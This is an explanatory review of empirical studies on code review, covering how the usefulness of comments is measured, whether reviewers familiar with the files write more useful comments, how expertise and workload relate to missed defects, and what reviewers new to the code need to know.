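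Another approach is to sort comments by kind and then look up how highly developers rate each kind. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 1,828 OpenDev comments into seventeen kinds, giving the models definitions but no training examples. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 46.2 out of 100 when it was also given the code. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Always choosing the most common kind scored 7.4. In a separate comparison, a smaller model trained on labelled comments scored 42.4, against 46.7 for Llama.

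Llama was best at identifying comments on visual layout, the kind that developers rate lowest, with an F1 score of 71.4. It scored only 10.4 on comments about missing or wrong functionality, which developers rate highest. There were only twelve of these comments, and most of the comments that Llama placed in the category didn't belong there. A team that used the model to monitor its reviews would count comments about layout fairly well but comments about serious faults very poorly. Even perfect sorting wouldn't show whether a particular comment helped, because Nguyen and colleagues use average ratings for each kind, and a comment about logic can be trivial or mistaken.

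All the language models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the text of the comment doesn't show whether Ruth already knew about the discount, or whether she edited the line afterwards. If the label depends on facts like these, there is a limit to how well any model can predict it from the comment alone.

### Acted-on rates

Bosu and colleagues report that teams' top requests included a way to track how effective review feedback was. One manager wanted to know about a comment, "did it result in a change that wouldn't have been there before". A change trigger answers only part of this question. It shows that an edit came after the comment, but the developer might have made the edit anyway.

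A company can apply the same test to comments written by an AI reviewer, a program that reads a change and posts comments on it. The acted-on rate is the share of those comments that developers mark as done or follow with an edit. It takes almost no effort to collect and can help a company choose between two versions of the reviewer, provided both review similar changes.

Comparing an AI reviewer with human colleagues is harder. A developer may make a pointless edit because a colleague asked for it and they have to keep working together, but the developer can ignore a program without offending anyone. In that case, a smaller share of the AI reviewer's comments would be acted on even if they were just as good. This rate can also overstate usefulness. Developers may act on nearly all the comments from an AI reviewer that posts only about typos. If a coding agent wrote the change and edits the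 code after every comment, the rate will be close to 100% regardless of how useful the comments are.

### What the measures miss

Usefulness density, the share of a reviewer's comments that are useful, doesn't account for the faults a reviewer misses. Suppose a change contains five faults. Daniel finds one and writes one comment, so his density is 100%. Agnes finds four but also asks two questions that lead nowhere, so her density is 67%, even though the team would prefer her review. Density resembles a classifier's precision. The review tool's records aren't enough to calculate recall, the share of faults found. For that, researchers need to know which faults were in the code, either because they planted them or because the faults came to light later.

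Change triggers and acted-on rates also count every edit as an improvement. If Daniel's review comment tells Ruth to make her code round each postage refund to the nearest pound, and she does, customers will get the wrong amount, but his comment will still count as useful. An author's rating may not correct this, because Ruth may think the advice was good.

Some of the most valuable comments lead to no edit. Suppose a colleague remembers that the shop's payment company refuses a second refund on one payment, and tells Ruth that her plan can't work. She withdraws the change. The comment saved the shop from a broken refund system, but it can't be a change trigger because there is no later version of the file. A warning that Ruth deals with in a separate change next week can't be one either. Bosu and colleagues found that authors occasionally marked useful comments as "Won't Fix" just to postpone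 the work, and the classifier may count those comments as not useful.

### Judging reviewers by the number

Bosu and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that teams use usefulness density to find parts of their code where reviews are weak, or to investigate a drop in a whole project's density. Managers could also use it to identify weak reviewers and help them improve. Identifying weak reviewers is the riskiest use, because reviewers who know they are being scored have reason to change their behaviour. The researchers analysed past comments and did not test how people would respond to a score.

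A reviewer could raise their density of useful comments without becoming more helpful. The easiest way is to stop asking questions and report only problems that the author is certain to fix, such as typos. Choosing small changes and avoiding build files would also help, since both are associated with higher density. Anyone in a CodeFlow review can set a thread's status, so a reviewer could also mark their own comments as resolved, which would influence the second most important attribute in the tree.

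The percentage of useful comments is also unreliable for one reviewer over a short period. If a reviewer has written thirty comments and 65% of them count as useful, the margin of error is about seventeen points either way, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. By comparison, the percentages for the five Microsoft projects, with at least 113,000 comments each, were only about five points apart.

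## Do reviewers who know the files write more useful comments?

At Microsoft, comments from people who had reviewed a file before were about twice as likely to be useful as comments from people reviewing it for the first time. In the open-source project Nova, researchers found no such advantage after adjusting for reviewers' other experience, and at a third organisation the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It is unclear whether the Microsoft result holds elsewhere.

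Many developers would expect reviewers who know the files to write more useful comments. Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey (2016) surveyed Mozilla developers for *Code Review Quality*. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), nearly all the developers surveyed thought that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of a review, and they blamed superficial reviews on unfamiliarity with the code.

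### First-time reviewers at Microsoft

Bosu and colleagues used their classifier's labels for about 1.5 million comments to compare reviewers by how many times they had previously reviewed the file. Depending on the project, 32% to 37% of comments from first-time reviewers were labelled useful, compared with 65% to 71% of comments from people who had reviewed the file at least once. The share rose with each earlier review up to about the fifth, then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

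Whether the reviewer had changed the file before made much less difference. The table gives usefulness densities for each project, first by whether the reviewer had ever changed the file and then by whether the reviewer and the author were on the same team.

| Project | All comments | Never changed the file | Had changed the file | Same team | Different team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 68.6% | 66% | 74% | 68.0% | 69.4% |
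| Bing | 64.2% | 60% | 71% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Visual Studio | 66.6% | 66% | 70% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Office | 68.0% | 67% | 72% | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| Exchange | 63.3% | 62% | 63% | 62.5% | 63.7% |

The advantage of having changed the file ranged from eleven points in Bing to one in Exchange. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. If reviewers learned something useful from each change, later changes should have helped too. Having changed a file may only indicate that a reviewer works on that part of the system.

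Bosu and colleagues suggest that past changes matter less than past reviews because many teams have new developers review code before letting them change it. Someone who changes a file for the first time has therefore usually reviewed it already. This also affects the comparison group. If Daniel had reviewed `refunds.py` sixteen times but never changed it, he would be in the same group as a colleague who had never opened it, and reviewers like him would raise the group's density.

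The researchers suggest that first-time reviewers did so badly because they don't know the design, so they ask questions to understand the code or report problems that don't exist. This is plausible, but the researchers did not report how many of these reviewers' comments were questions or false alarms.

### How many comments came from first-time reviewers?

Bosu and colleagues don't give this number, but the densities allow a rough estimate. The midpoints of the two ranges are 34.5% for first-time reviewers and 68% for the others, and the overall density was 65.5%. If first-time reviewers wrote a share *p* of the comments, then

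34.5*p* + 68(1 − *p*) = 65.5,

so *p* = 2.5/33.5, or about 7.5%. That is roughly one comment in thirteen.

The estimate assumes that all three densities describe the same set of comments, and that the midpoints are close to the true averages across the five projects, even though Bing alone supplied nearly half the comments. The estimate is very sensitive to the second assumption. If the density for people who had reviewed the file before were 66% instead of 68%, the share would be under 2%, and if it were 71%, the share would be 15%.

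The first assumption may also be wrong. In the table, both of Bing's team figures (67.8% and 68.6%) are higher than its overall density (64.2%), and both of Office's are lower. A weighted average must fall between the figures it combines, so the team comparison probably used a different set of comments from the overall count. The comparison of first-time reviewers with others may also have used a different set.

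If the estimate is about right, removing all comments by first-time reviewers would have raised Microsoft's overall share of useful comments only from 65.5% to 68%. The effect is a bigger concern for an author whose only reviewer has never seen the file.

### Reviewers from other teams, and changes to many files

In the five projects Bosu and colleagues studied, about three quarters of comments came from the code author's own team, a group of roughly four to ten developers under one manager. Comments from other teams were slightly more useful in all five projects. The researchers had expected the opposite, because reviewers know their teammates' abilities and have a stake in their code. The difference was under 1.5 points everywhere except Visual Studio, where it was about three, and the researchers considered it too small to matter.

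Many reviewers from other teams had probably reviewed the files before, perhaps because their own code depended on those files. If all the first-time reviewers had come from other teams, they would have written about 30% of the comments from those teams and lowered the density of useful comments among them by about ten points.

Density was slightly lower for changes to many files, but it stayed between roughly 60% and 70% for changes of up to forty files. The researchers still recommended submitting smaller changes. A change to many files is also more likely to include a file the reviewer has never seen, so some of this decline could be due to unfamiliarity. It is less plausible that change size explains most of the gap between first-time reviewers and others, because that gap is more than thirty points and small and large changes differ by only about ten.

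### The regression on Nova comments

In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu scored the usefulness of 2,500 comments from Nova. Comments that weren't useful scored zero, and useful ones received the average rating that survey respondents had given to examples of the same kind, such as 4.26 for missing functionality and 2.71 for visual layout.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression to these scores. They started with 21 factors, but some of these were so closely related that a regression couldn't separate their effects. Where the correlation was 0.7 or more, they kept one factor and dropped the rest:

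- They kept the reviewer's share of the code in the file. They dropped the number of times the reviewer had changed it, the reviewer's share of all changes to it, and a version of that share that gave recent changes more weight.
- They kept the number of files the reviewer had submitted to the project, and dropped the total number of reviews the reviewer had done.
- They kept the complexity of the file and dropped its length.
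- They kept the number of files in the change and dropped the number of directories.

The number of times the reviewer had reviewed the file was not closely correlated with any other factor, so it stayed in the analysis. The table shows the results for five of the fifteen remaining factors. For those marked "log", the coefficient is the difference in score that goes with a tenfold increase in the factor.

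| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews of the file (log) | 0.017 | −0.052 to 0.086 |
| Share of the file's code | −0.006 | −0.027 to 0.014 |
| Files submitted to the project (log) | 0.134 | 0.069 to 0.199 |
| Earlier reviews with the same author (log) | −0.040 | −0.076 to −0.004 |
| Files in the change | −0.001 | −0.008 to 0.006 |

Neither measure of file familiarity was significantly associated with usefulness. Coding experience in the project was, but weakly. A reviewer who had submitted a thousand files would be expected to score only 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale than one who had submitted ten.

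The whole model explained 2.6% of the variation in scores. Turzo and Bosu attribute this partly to the large number of comments about minor matters such as documentation, which almost anyone could write. The low figure doesn't contradict the Microsoft result. If one comment in thirteen comes from a first-time reviewer, even a gap of 33 percentage points explains only about 3% of the variation in whether comments are useful, because nearly all the comments come from returning reviewers.

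Reviewers who had often reviewed with the same author wrote slightly less useful comments. They were also more likely to discuss the code, comment on documentation or raise false alarms, relative to reporting functional faults. Turzo and Bosu suggest that such pairs know each other's strengths and stop checking them, and they recommend rotating reviewers. Neither this result nor the team comparison at Microsoft supports the idea that a reviewer who knows the author is more useful.

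The two studies' results differ for large changes. In Nova, the number of files in a change had no significant association with the usefulness score, and functional comments became more likely relative to every other kind as the number of files rose. Changes to many files may contain more faults to find.

### A much smaller gap at another company

The percentages that Rahman and colleagues reported imply that 56% of comments (539 of 960) were useful when the reviewer had reviewed the file before, and 51% (79 of 156) when the reviewer had not. The margin of error on this five- or six-point gap is about eight points, even if the comments were all independent. The data are compatible with no difference or with a gap of up to about fourteen points, but not with the 33-point gap at Microsoft.

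People who had changed the file did slightly worse than people who hadn't, at 54% and 57%, although this difference could also be chance. The researchers called the result "a bit counter-intuitive".

They nevertheless concluded that more experience of reviewing a file definitely helps. They report, for example, that the most experienced quarter of reviewers wrote 160 useful comments and 126 others. But that means 56% of their comments were useful, almost exactly the average for all comments. The counts are also close to a quarter of the 618 useful comments and a quarter of the 498 others. The researchers appear to have split the useful comments and the others separately into four by reviewer experience, which would produce counts like these whether or not experience helped.

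Their other tests are hard to interpret. One test showed a significant difference between useful and other comments in the number of changes the reviewer had made to the whole system, while another did not (p = 0.27). The two tests should give similar results when comparing the same two groups, so the researchers must have used them for different comparisons.

In their 2021 literature review, Davila and Nunes concluded from this study and Microsoft's that reviewers who know the code better are more likely to give useful feedback. Given the densities above, almost all the support for that conclusion comes from the Microsoft study. The Nova study came out after their review.

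### Why do the results differ?

The three studies rule out sample size as the main reason and make a difference in measurement alone an unlikely explanation. They can't separate the effects of questions, statistical controls and the choice of reviewers.

The Nova study had only 2,500 comments, but that should have been enough to detect a gap as large as the one at Microsoft. If 7.5% of the comments came from first-time reviewers, there would be about 190 of them, and the margin of error on the share that were useful would be about seven percentage points.

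The regression supports the same conclusion. A useful comment in Nova scored about 3.7 on average, so a 33-percentage-point increase in the chance of being useful would raise the average score by about 1.2 points. The regression's confidence interval puts the gain from a tenfold increase in earlier reviews below 0.1 points. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the regression assumes steady growth on a log scale and would capture only part of a sudden jump between the first review and the second. Still, a jump of that size should have shown up to some extent. The study could more easily have missed differences of four or five percentage points, like those Microsoft found in some projects between reviewers who had changed a file and those who hadn't.

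**Measures of usefulness.** In practice, the Nova scores are similar to Microsoft's yes-or-no labels. Comments that weren't useful scored zero and almost all the others scored between 2.7 and 4.5, so most of the variation in scores comes from whether a comment was useful at all.

Rahman and colleagues counted a comment as useful if an edit followed within ten lines of it. This measure is closer to the main signal in Microsoft's classifier, yet they found a far smaller gap between reviewers who knew the files and those who didn't. A ten-line window also catches unrelated edits, which would hide part of any real difference. But unrelated edits would also make more comments count as useful, and only 55.5% of comments at that company did, ten points lower than at Microsoft.

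**Questions and classifier errors.** First-time reviewers may have scored badly at Microsoft because they asked questions, which the classifier counted as not useful. When Bosu and colleagues checked the classifier against code authors' ratings, it labelled half of the not-useful comments as useful. If it made that mistake equally often for everyone, at least half of every group's comments would be classified as useful, but only 32% to 37% of first-time reviewers' comments were. Either the classifier makes this mistake much less often than it did in that small check, or its error rates are different for first-time reviewers' comments.

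If the classifier had the lower error rates from the researchers' earlier test, and they were the same for all reviewers, the true densities would be about 22% and 74%, a larger gap than the one measured. But if the classifier is more likely to mark useful comments as not useful when they come from first-time reviewers, perhaps because their questions start long threads, part of the measured gap is due to classification error.

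The other two studies give mixed evidence about questions. In Nova, reviewers who had written more of the file made relatively fewer discussion comments, but how often they had reviewed it before made no significant difference to the kind of comment they made. Rahman and colleagues found that useful and other comments contained similar proportions of questions. So at their company, asking more questions would not have lowered a first-time reviewer's density by much, which could help explain the smaller gap.

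Questions are unlikely to explain all of Microsoft's gap. The gap would close only if about half of the first-time reviewers' comments that the classifier labeled not useful were in fact useful. Given what the Microsoft interviewees thought of such questions, they would probably have labeled many of these comments not useful too.

Bosu and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between first-time reviewers and everyone else, such as coding experience in the project, which was associated with useful comments in Nova. Being new to the company is unlikely to explain the Microsoft gap, because new hires there trailed longer-serving colleagues by ten points at most. Knowledge of the particular project might explain more of it.

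New files could also have distorted the Microsoft comparison. When Ruth adds a file to the bookshop's code, everyone who reviews it is a first-time reviewer, even Agnes, who may know the rest of the project thoroughly. If comments on new files tend to be less useful for some other reason, first-time reviewers will look worse than they are. Turzo and Bosu adjusted for this. In Nova, comments on new files scored slightly higher than others, but the difference was not significant.

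Researchers could repeat the Nova analysis without its controls. If reviewers who had seen the file before then scored much higher, the adjustment for project experience would be a likely reason for the conflict. Turzo and Bosu have published their data, so anyone can try this. Outsiders can't run the opposite test, which would add project experience to the Microsoft comparison. *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023) reports that non-disclosure agreements keep the Microsoft data private.

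First-time reviewers at Microsoft and in OpenDev may differ because of how they were chosen. At Microsoft, many were probably new developers whose teams wanted them to learn the code by reviewing it. In OpenDev, authors can invite reviewers, but contributors with the necessary access can also assign themselves. Someone who volunteers to review an unfamiliar file may do so because the change involves something they understand well, such as a database they use in their own work. They could write useful comments on their first review of the file, while a new developer assigned the same change might offer little except questions. None of the three studies recorded why each reviewer took part, so their data can't show how much this matters.

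## Do expert or less busy reviewers miss fewer defects?

At Mozilla, experienced reviewers were slightly less likely than others to approve a change that later appeared to have caused a bug, and reviewers with many requests waiting were slightly more likely to do so. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the change's size. In two other open-source systems, modules had more defects when many of their contributors had little experience with them, but it is unclear whether inexperienced reviewers were the cause.

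Usefulness density doesn't count the defects a reviewer misses. To study those, researchers usually use later bug fixes to identify which approved changes were faulty.

### Tracing a bug back to a review

One common method, SZZ, takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Suppose Ruth's postage change goes into the bookshop's code in March, with Daniel's approval, and still divides by the discounted order total. In May a customer complains, the shop opens a bug report, and Agnes replaces the faulty line. SZZ then works backwards:

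1. It finds Agnes's fix, for example from the bug number in her description of it.
2. It compares the file with the version just before the fix and lists the lines that Agnes removed or replaced.
3. It looks up the most recent change to each of those lines, which leads to Ruth's change.
4. It discards any change made after the bug report, since that change can't have caused the bug.
5. It labels the remaining changes as bug-inducing.

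Researchers can then look up who reviewed Ruth's change and count Daniel's approval as a miss.

The method ignores lines that a fix adds. If Ruth had forgotten to check for an order total of zero, Agnes could fix the bug by adding two lines and removing none, and SZZ would blame nobody. It can also blame the wrong person. If a colleague re-indented Ruth's line in April, the search stops at that change and blames the colleague. If Agnes tidies a neighbouring line while fixing the bug, SZZ puts some of the blame on whoever wrote that line. The count also leaves out bugs that nobody reports.

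In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues applied SZZ to a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They checked the 429 candidate changes that SZZ had produced for 100 randomly chosen commits and found 39 false positives (9%). All 39 were changes to formatting, comments or blank lines, so the researchers apparently didn't check whether the other candidates had really caused a bug. SZZ produced an average of more than four candidates per commit, which suggests that many had not.

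Mozilla's records introduce another error. Its bug tracker also holds feature requests and doesn't distinguish them from bugs, so the researchers treated every change as a bug fix. Old code can therefore be counted as faulty when a developer replaced it only to add a feature. By this count, 54% of reviews missed a bug, while two earlier studies classed 30% and 42% of Mozilla changes as buggy. The 54% is probably too high, but comparisons between reviewers can still be informative if the errors affect all reviewers about equally.

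### Experience and waiting requests at Mozilla

The Mozilla data covered 28,127 reviews, by 469 reviewers, of changes that went into the main code in 2013. The researchers also searched the first half of 2014 for fixes, so a bug introduced in January 2013 had about eighteen months to be found and fixed, while one introduced in December had about six.

Kononenko and colleagues measured a reviewer's experience as the number of reviews they had completed, including those from before 2013. For workload, they counted the review requests waiting for that person, which they call a "best effort" approximation. Many requests had never received an answer, so they left out any that were still open on 1 January 2014. This removed abandoned requests, but also real ones from the last weeks of 2013. Two-line and six-hundred-line changes count equally, and the measure omits a reviewer's other work, such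 as writing code.

They then used a linear regression to model whether each review had missed a bug, adjusting for the size of the change, the number of files and other factors. The table shows their coefficients converted into percentage points, assuming they used natural logarithms. If they used base-10 logarithms, every figure would be less than half as large.

| Difference between two reviews | All of Mozilla | Core | Firefox | Firefox for Android |
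|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has done ten times as many reviews | −3 | −3 | −7 | −9 |
| Reviewer has nine requests waiting instead of none | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 |
| Change has ten times as many lines | +23 | +23 | +25 | +26 |

All these associations were statistically significant. However, the four columns are not independent evidence, because the first includes the other three and two thirds of its reviews came from Core. The models explained 12% to 17% of the variation in whether reviews missed bugs.

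The experience effect may be small partly because few of the reviewers were beginners. At Mozilla, a module's owners and their designated peers normally review its code, although others with permission to change the core code can also review. The study therefore mostly compared reviewers who already knew the area with reviewers who knew it better.

The study also can't show which kind of experience helped. The researchers counted each reviewer's past reviews in the module under review, but in two of the models this count overlapped too closely with other factors to include. The selection procedure dropped it from the Firefox model. It stayed in the Firefox for Android model, where reviewers with more experience of the module missed slightly more bugs than others with the same total experience. The researchers did not measure familiarity with the individual files, which was associated with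 much more useful comments at Microsoft.

### When the expert is also the busiest

The regression included both experience and waiting requests, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each with the other held constant. Suppose Agnes has completed 999 reviews and has 19 requests waiting, while a colleague has completed 99 and has one waiting. By the estimates for all of Mozilla, Agnes's experience makes her three percentage points less likely than her colleague to miss a bug, but her longer queue makes her four points more likely to miss one. Overall, her colleague would be about one point less likely to miss a bug. In Firefox, the difference would be two points.

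These differences are too small to justify choosing the colleague for any one change, but they suggest that a team can lose the benefit of its best reviewers by sending them every change. Kononenko and colleagues recommended making each reviewer's queue visible so that whoever assigns reviews can spread the work among reviewers.

The queue may not have caused the misses. Queues may grow in the weeks before a release, when code authors also hurry and make more mistakes. A long queue might lead to missed defects by making reviewers read too fast, but the evidence on fast reviewing is inconsistent. In a study of defects in Qt, reviews faster than 200 lines an hour were among the strongest predictors of defects in one release, but the researchers had to drop the measure from their analysis of the previous release because it overlapped with other measures.

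A second reviewer may help more than a single reviewer with more experience. At Mozilla, changes to core infrastructure or to how modules interact need an additional "super review" from one of about thirty highly experienced developers. The researchers expected these changes to be more prone to bugs, yet reviews of them were 14 percentage points less likely to miss a bug across Mozilla and 18 points less likely in Core, with no significant difference in Firefox. Super review adds both expertise and another person, so the result can't separate their effects.

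In a separate regression that left out experience, a review was about nine percentage points less likely to miss a defect if three developers had commented on the bug instead of one, again assuming natural logarithms. However, reviewers who wrote more comments missed slightly more bugs in two of the four models. The researchers suggest that people comment a lot when a change worries them, in which case the comments are a sign of a bad change and not a cause of missed bugs.

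### Modules with many inexperienced contributors

Thongtanunam and colleagues compared whole modules instead of single reviews. They asked whether defects were more common in modules where many contributors had done little authoring and little reviewing. They put a contributor in this group if their authoring and reviewing shares, as defined earlier, were both 5% or less over the six months before a release. Someone who wrote none of the refund module's forty changes and reviewed only one would be in the group, but Daniel, a minor author and major reviewer of that module, would not.

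The researchers counted a module as defective if developers fixed a bug in it during the two months after the release. To find the fixes, they searched change descriptions for bug numbers and words such as "fix". When they checked samples of fifty by hand, 88% to 92% were real fixes. They used only modules in which every change had been reviewed, so that unreviewed changes couldn't account for the defects.

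In all six Qt and OpenStack releases studied, defective modules had a larger share of inexperienced contributors than clean ones. The effect was medium in one release and large in five. A large effect means that a randomly chosen defective module has a larger share than a randomly chosen clean one at least 74% of the time, ignoring ties. The association remained significant in five of the six releases after the researchers adjusted for module size, the amount of recent change and how that change was spread across files.

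Contributors who, like Daniel, wrote little code but reviewed a lot showed the opposite pattern. They made up a larger share of the contributors to clean modules, and in four releases this association also held after adjustment.

The 5% threshold makes these results harder to interpret. A person who reviews one change alone has a reviewing share of 10% in a module with ten changes, but 1% in a module with a hundred. The same work therefore counts as experienced in a quiet module and inexperienced in a busy one, and busy modules have more opportunities for defects. Adjusting for the number of changed lines removes only part of this problem. Thongtanunam and colleagues also had to leave the number of contributors out of the model because it was too closely correlated with the share of inexperienced contributors, so they can't tell whether defects come from inexperienced people or from a large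 number of people.

The study also does not show that inexperienced reviewers missed the defects. The group includes people who wrote one change and reviewed nothing, and the researchers did not trace each defect to a particular review. Perhaps experienced reviewers approved most of the faulty changes, and the defects came from authors who didn't know the module.

### Another analysis of the same releases

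Later research gives some support to that explanation. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated an analysis from *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* (McIntosh and colleagues), which had related defects after release to how much of the code people reviewed and how actively they took part. The 2020 study used the original data on Qt 5.0 and 5.1, two of the releases in the ownership study, and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser.

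One of their measures counted changes that no major author of the module had written or approved. It was significant in some Chrome releases but not in others, and most other measures of reviewing were not significant in any Chrome release. For Qt, models that included the reviewing measures explained 62% and 66% of the variation in defects in the two releases, compared with 61% and 64% for models without them.

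The results also depended on which variables the researchers kept. Many of the measures are correlated, so an analyst has to drop some, and a different choice can make another measure look important. Krutauz and colleagues couldn't confirm that reviewing measures predicted defects, even with the original Qt data. They discussed this with McIntosh, who said he did not expect such measures to explain more than the traditional ones.

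To make fewer such choices, they also fitted Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how all the variables depend on one another. In the network for all the releases combined, only three variables were directly linked to defects: the module's earlier defects, its size, and its number of minor authors (people who wrote less than 5% of the changes). In the Chrome releases, 76% of modules with at least one minor author had defects, compared with 25% of the others. The threshold is a problem here too, because a module needs at least 21 changes before anyone can have written less than 5% of them.

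Reviewers may still make a difference despite these results. If good reviewers kept bugs out of a module last year, the module will have fewer earlier defects, so a model that adjusts for earlier defects will hide part of their contribution. The Mozilla result is also about single reviews, so defect counts for whole modules can't confirm or refute it. But Kononenko and colleagues dropped overlapping variables in much the same way, and nobody has shown that the small effects they found would remain with a different choice of variables.

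### Experts may get the riskier changes

SZZ records that a reviewer missed a fault, but not how many faults the reviewer caught. Missing one of ten faults in a difficult change therefore counts the same as missing the only fault in an easy one. This can hide the benefit of expertise if experts review the harder changes.

Agnes can be much better than a generalist at finding faults and still have a worse record, because she reviews more of the risky changes. Suppose 70% of the bookshop's risky changes contain a fault, compared with 20% of its routine ones. Agnes misses 30% of the faults she could have found, and a generalist misses 50%. If 80% of Agnes's reviews are of risky changes, 60% of the changes she reviews are faulty, and she lets a fault through in 18% of her reviews. If only 20% of the generalist's reviews are of risky changes, 30% of the changes the generalist reviews are faulty,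 and the generalist lets a fault through in 15% of reviews.

Mozilla's rules make such a pattern likely, because reviewers who feel unable to give an expert opinion can pass a change to someone better qualified. Difficult changes therefore tend to go to experts. Adjusting for size doesn't fully correct for this, since a six-line change to how Firefox stores passwords can be riskier than six hundred lines of new menus. The true benefit of experience could therefore be larger than estimated.

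If the most trusted reviewers have both the longest queues and the hardest changes, some of the misses that seem to come from overwork are due to the difficulty of the changes. A study could then overstate the harm of a long queue as well as understate the value of experience.

Risky code doesn't always get the most careful review, however. Krutauz and colleagues found that changes merged without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects. If inexperienced people were also left to review the most defect-prone files, comparing the defects they miss with those experts miss would make experts look better than they are.

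### Testing reviewers on the same code

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same code with known faults and scoring each person by the share of faults they find. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) used this design in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. According to a paper reposted by HackerNoon, they asked developers to find vulnerabilities planted in Anchor CMS, a web application.

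An experiment like this can compare reviewers by general experience or knowledge of security, but it can't measure the benefit of knowing the files if none of them has worked on the application before. To measure that, the bookshop would have to plant faults in `refunds.py` and ask both Agnes and equally experienced developers from elsewhere to review it. Participants also know there are security flaws to find, so they will notice some that they would miss on an ordinary working day.

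Small experiments can detect only large differences. Suppose twenty experts and twenty generalists each look for five planted faults, and both groups find about 60% of them. Even if everyone within a group were equally skilled, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about fourteen percentage points, so an advantage of five or ten points could easily go unnoticed.

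## What does a reviewer new to the code need to know?

A reviewer who doesn't know the code has to find out why the author is making the change, how the surrounding code behaves, and which rules the system must follow. A good change description explains the reason, and reading more of the project usually shows how the code behaves. But some rules are known only to people who have worked on the system, and a new reviewer may not realise they need to ask about them.

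### Understanding is the main difficulty

Bacchelli and Bird watched seventeen developers and testers from sixteen Microsoft teams carry out a real review, asking each to explain the work as if to a newcomer, and then interviewed them. None of the planned questions was about understanding, but the participants kept raising it. A senior developer said the hardest part of a review was working out the reason for the change, and a tester said understanding the code took up most of the time.

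The researchers also sorted 570 comments from CodeFlow by subject. Improvements to the code, such as making it easier to read, came first with 29%. Questions and answers about what the change did or why came second, and defects came fourth with 14%. The sample probably overstates how common questions are, because the researchers drew it from threads with at least two comments. A question and its answer meet that minimum, but a single remark that the code's author acts on without replying does not.

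Of the 78 comments about defects, most were about small logic errors and only 6 were about higher-level problems. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to a lack of understanding. The programmers they surveyed said that finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other aim of code review. Proposing a different solution ranked second, and improving the code required less. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code outside their own area.

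Of the 873 programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. They described that feedback as more detailed and more likely to point out subtle defects, while other reviewers comment on naming and style. These are opinions, since the researchers didn't time reviews or compare the two groups' comments, but they are consistent with the finding that first-time reviewers' comments at Microsoft were less useful. One respondent said that reviewing a small change to unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change contains. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how long a reviewer new to the code will need.

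Reviewers who know some of the changed files tend to open those first, and often skip the description if they own the files. Others start with the description, take longer to write their first comment, and sometimes ask why the author is making the change. If the description isn't enough, they run the code, send an email or go to see the author. Bacchelli and Bird estimate that 20% to 40% of cases end in a face-to-face conversation. The review tool doesn't record those conversations, so studies based on stored comments miss them.

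### What reviewers ask

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, used reviewers' questions as evidence of what they needed to know. They collected 900 discussion threads from OpenStack, Android and Qt, each of which began with a reviewer's comment containing a question mark. Two of the researchers worked out a set of categories, and a third then sorted all 900 threads independently and disagreed about only six. They discarded about 4% of the threads, including sarcastic remarks that only looked like questions. The rest fell into seven groups:

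- Would another solution work? One reviewer asked whether some code could move out of a loop, since the owner was always an administrator.
- Has the reviewer understood the change correctly? A reviewer who noticed a heading with nothing under it asked whether the author had kept it to point out that the classes below were written in C++.
- Why did the author do it this way? A reviewer asked why one piece of code had replaced another, and where exactly the old one had failed.
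- How does the surrounding code behave? A reviewer asked when a condition could be false but not undefined, and the author replied with the file and line where this happens.
- Is this code necessary? A reviewer asked just that, and the author answered that it was needed only in some cases but that he generally added it anyway.
- Can a specialist help? A reviewer who couldn't solve a problem named two colleagues and asked for ideas before the next release.
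- Should the author split the change? A reviewer asked whether an apparently unrelated edit belonged in a separate commit, and the author explained how it was related.

Questions about alternative solutions were by far the most common in all three projects. Questions to check the reviewer's understanding came second, questions about reasons were also common, and questions about splitting the change were the rarest. But many of the questions about alternatives were really suggestions, and someone who asks whether a line could move out of a loop has usually understood the line already. The researchers didn't record how well each reviewer knew the files. A reviewer new to the code may well ask fewer questions about alternatives and more about reasons and surrounding code.

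Reviewers waited longest for answers to questions about other solutions and about whether code was necessary. The median wait was about seven hours, compared with about five for most other kinds of question, and a quarter of these answers took roughly a day or more. Requests for a specialist got a first reply after a median of one hour. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the order could be due to chance.

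About 18% of the threads got no reply, but authors often adopted a suggested solution without answering the question.

Pascarella and colleagues also discussed the results with four experienced open-source reviewers and three employees of a company that assesses software quality. The employees said that questions to check understanding were uncommon in their reviews, because they could walk over to the colleague who wrote the code. One of the open-source reviewers had seen descriptions that had nothing in common with the code.

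### Confusion, and approving without understanding

Confused reviewers don't always ask questions. In *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues looked for other signs of confusion, which they defined broadly to include doubt and lack of knowledge. They took comments from Android reviews and kept those with words that can express uncertainty, such as "maybe". Four people read 400 general comments and 400 attached to particular lines, and judged whether each writer was confused. The four ignored words used only to be polite, as in "Maybe add a test". Their agreement was moderate, and somewhat better for the general comments.

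Among the comments that passed the filter, the study found confusion in 18% of the general ones and 21% of those on particular lines. If the discarded comments contained no confusion, the shares among all Android comments would be roughly 2% and 9%. The true shares must be higher, because the filter can miss confused comments such as "Why did you change this?"

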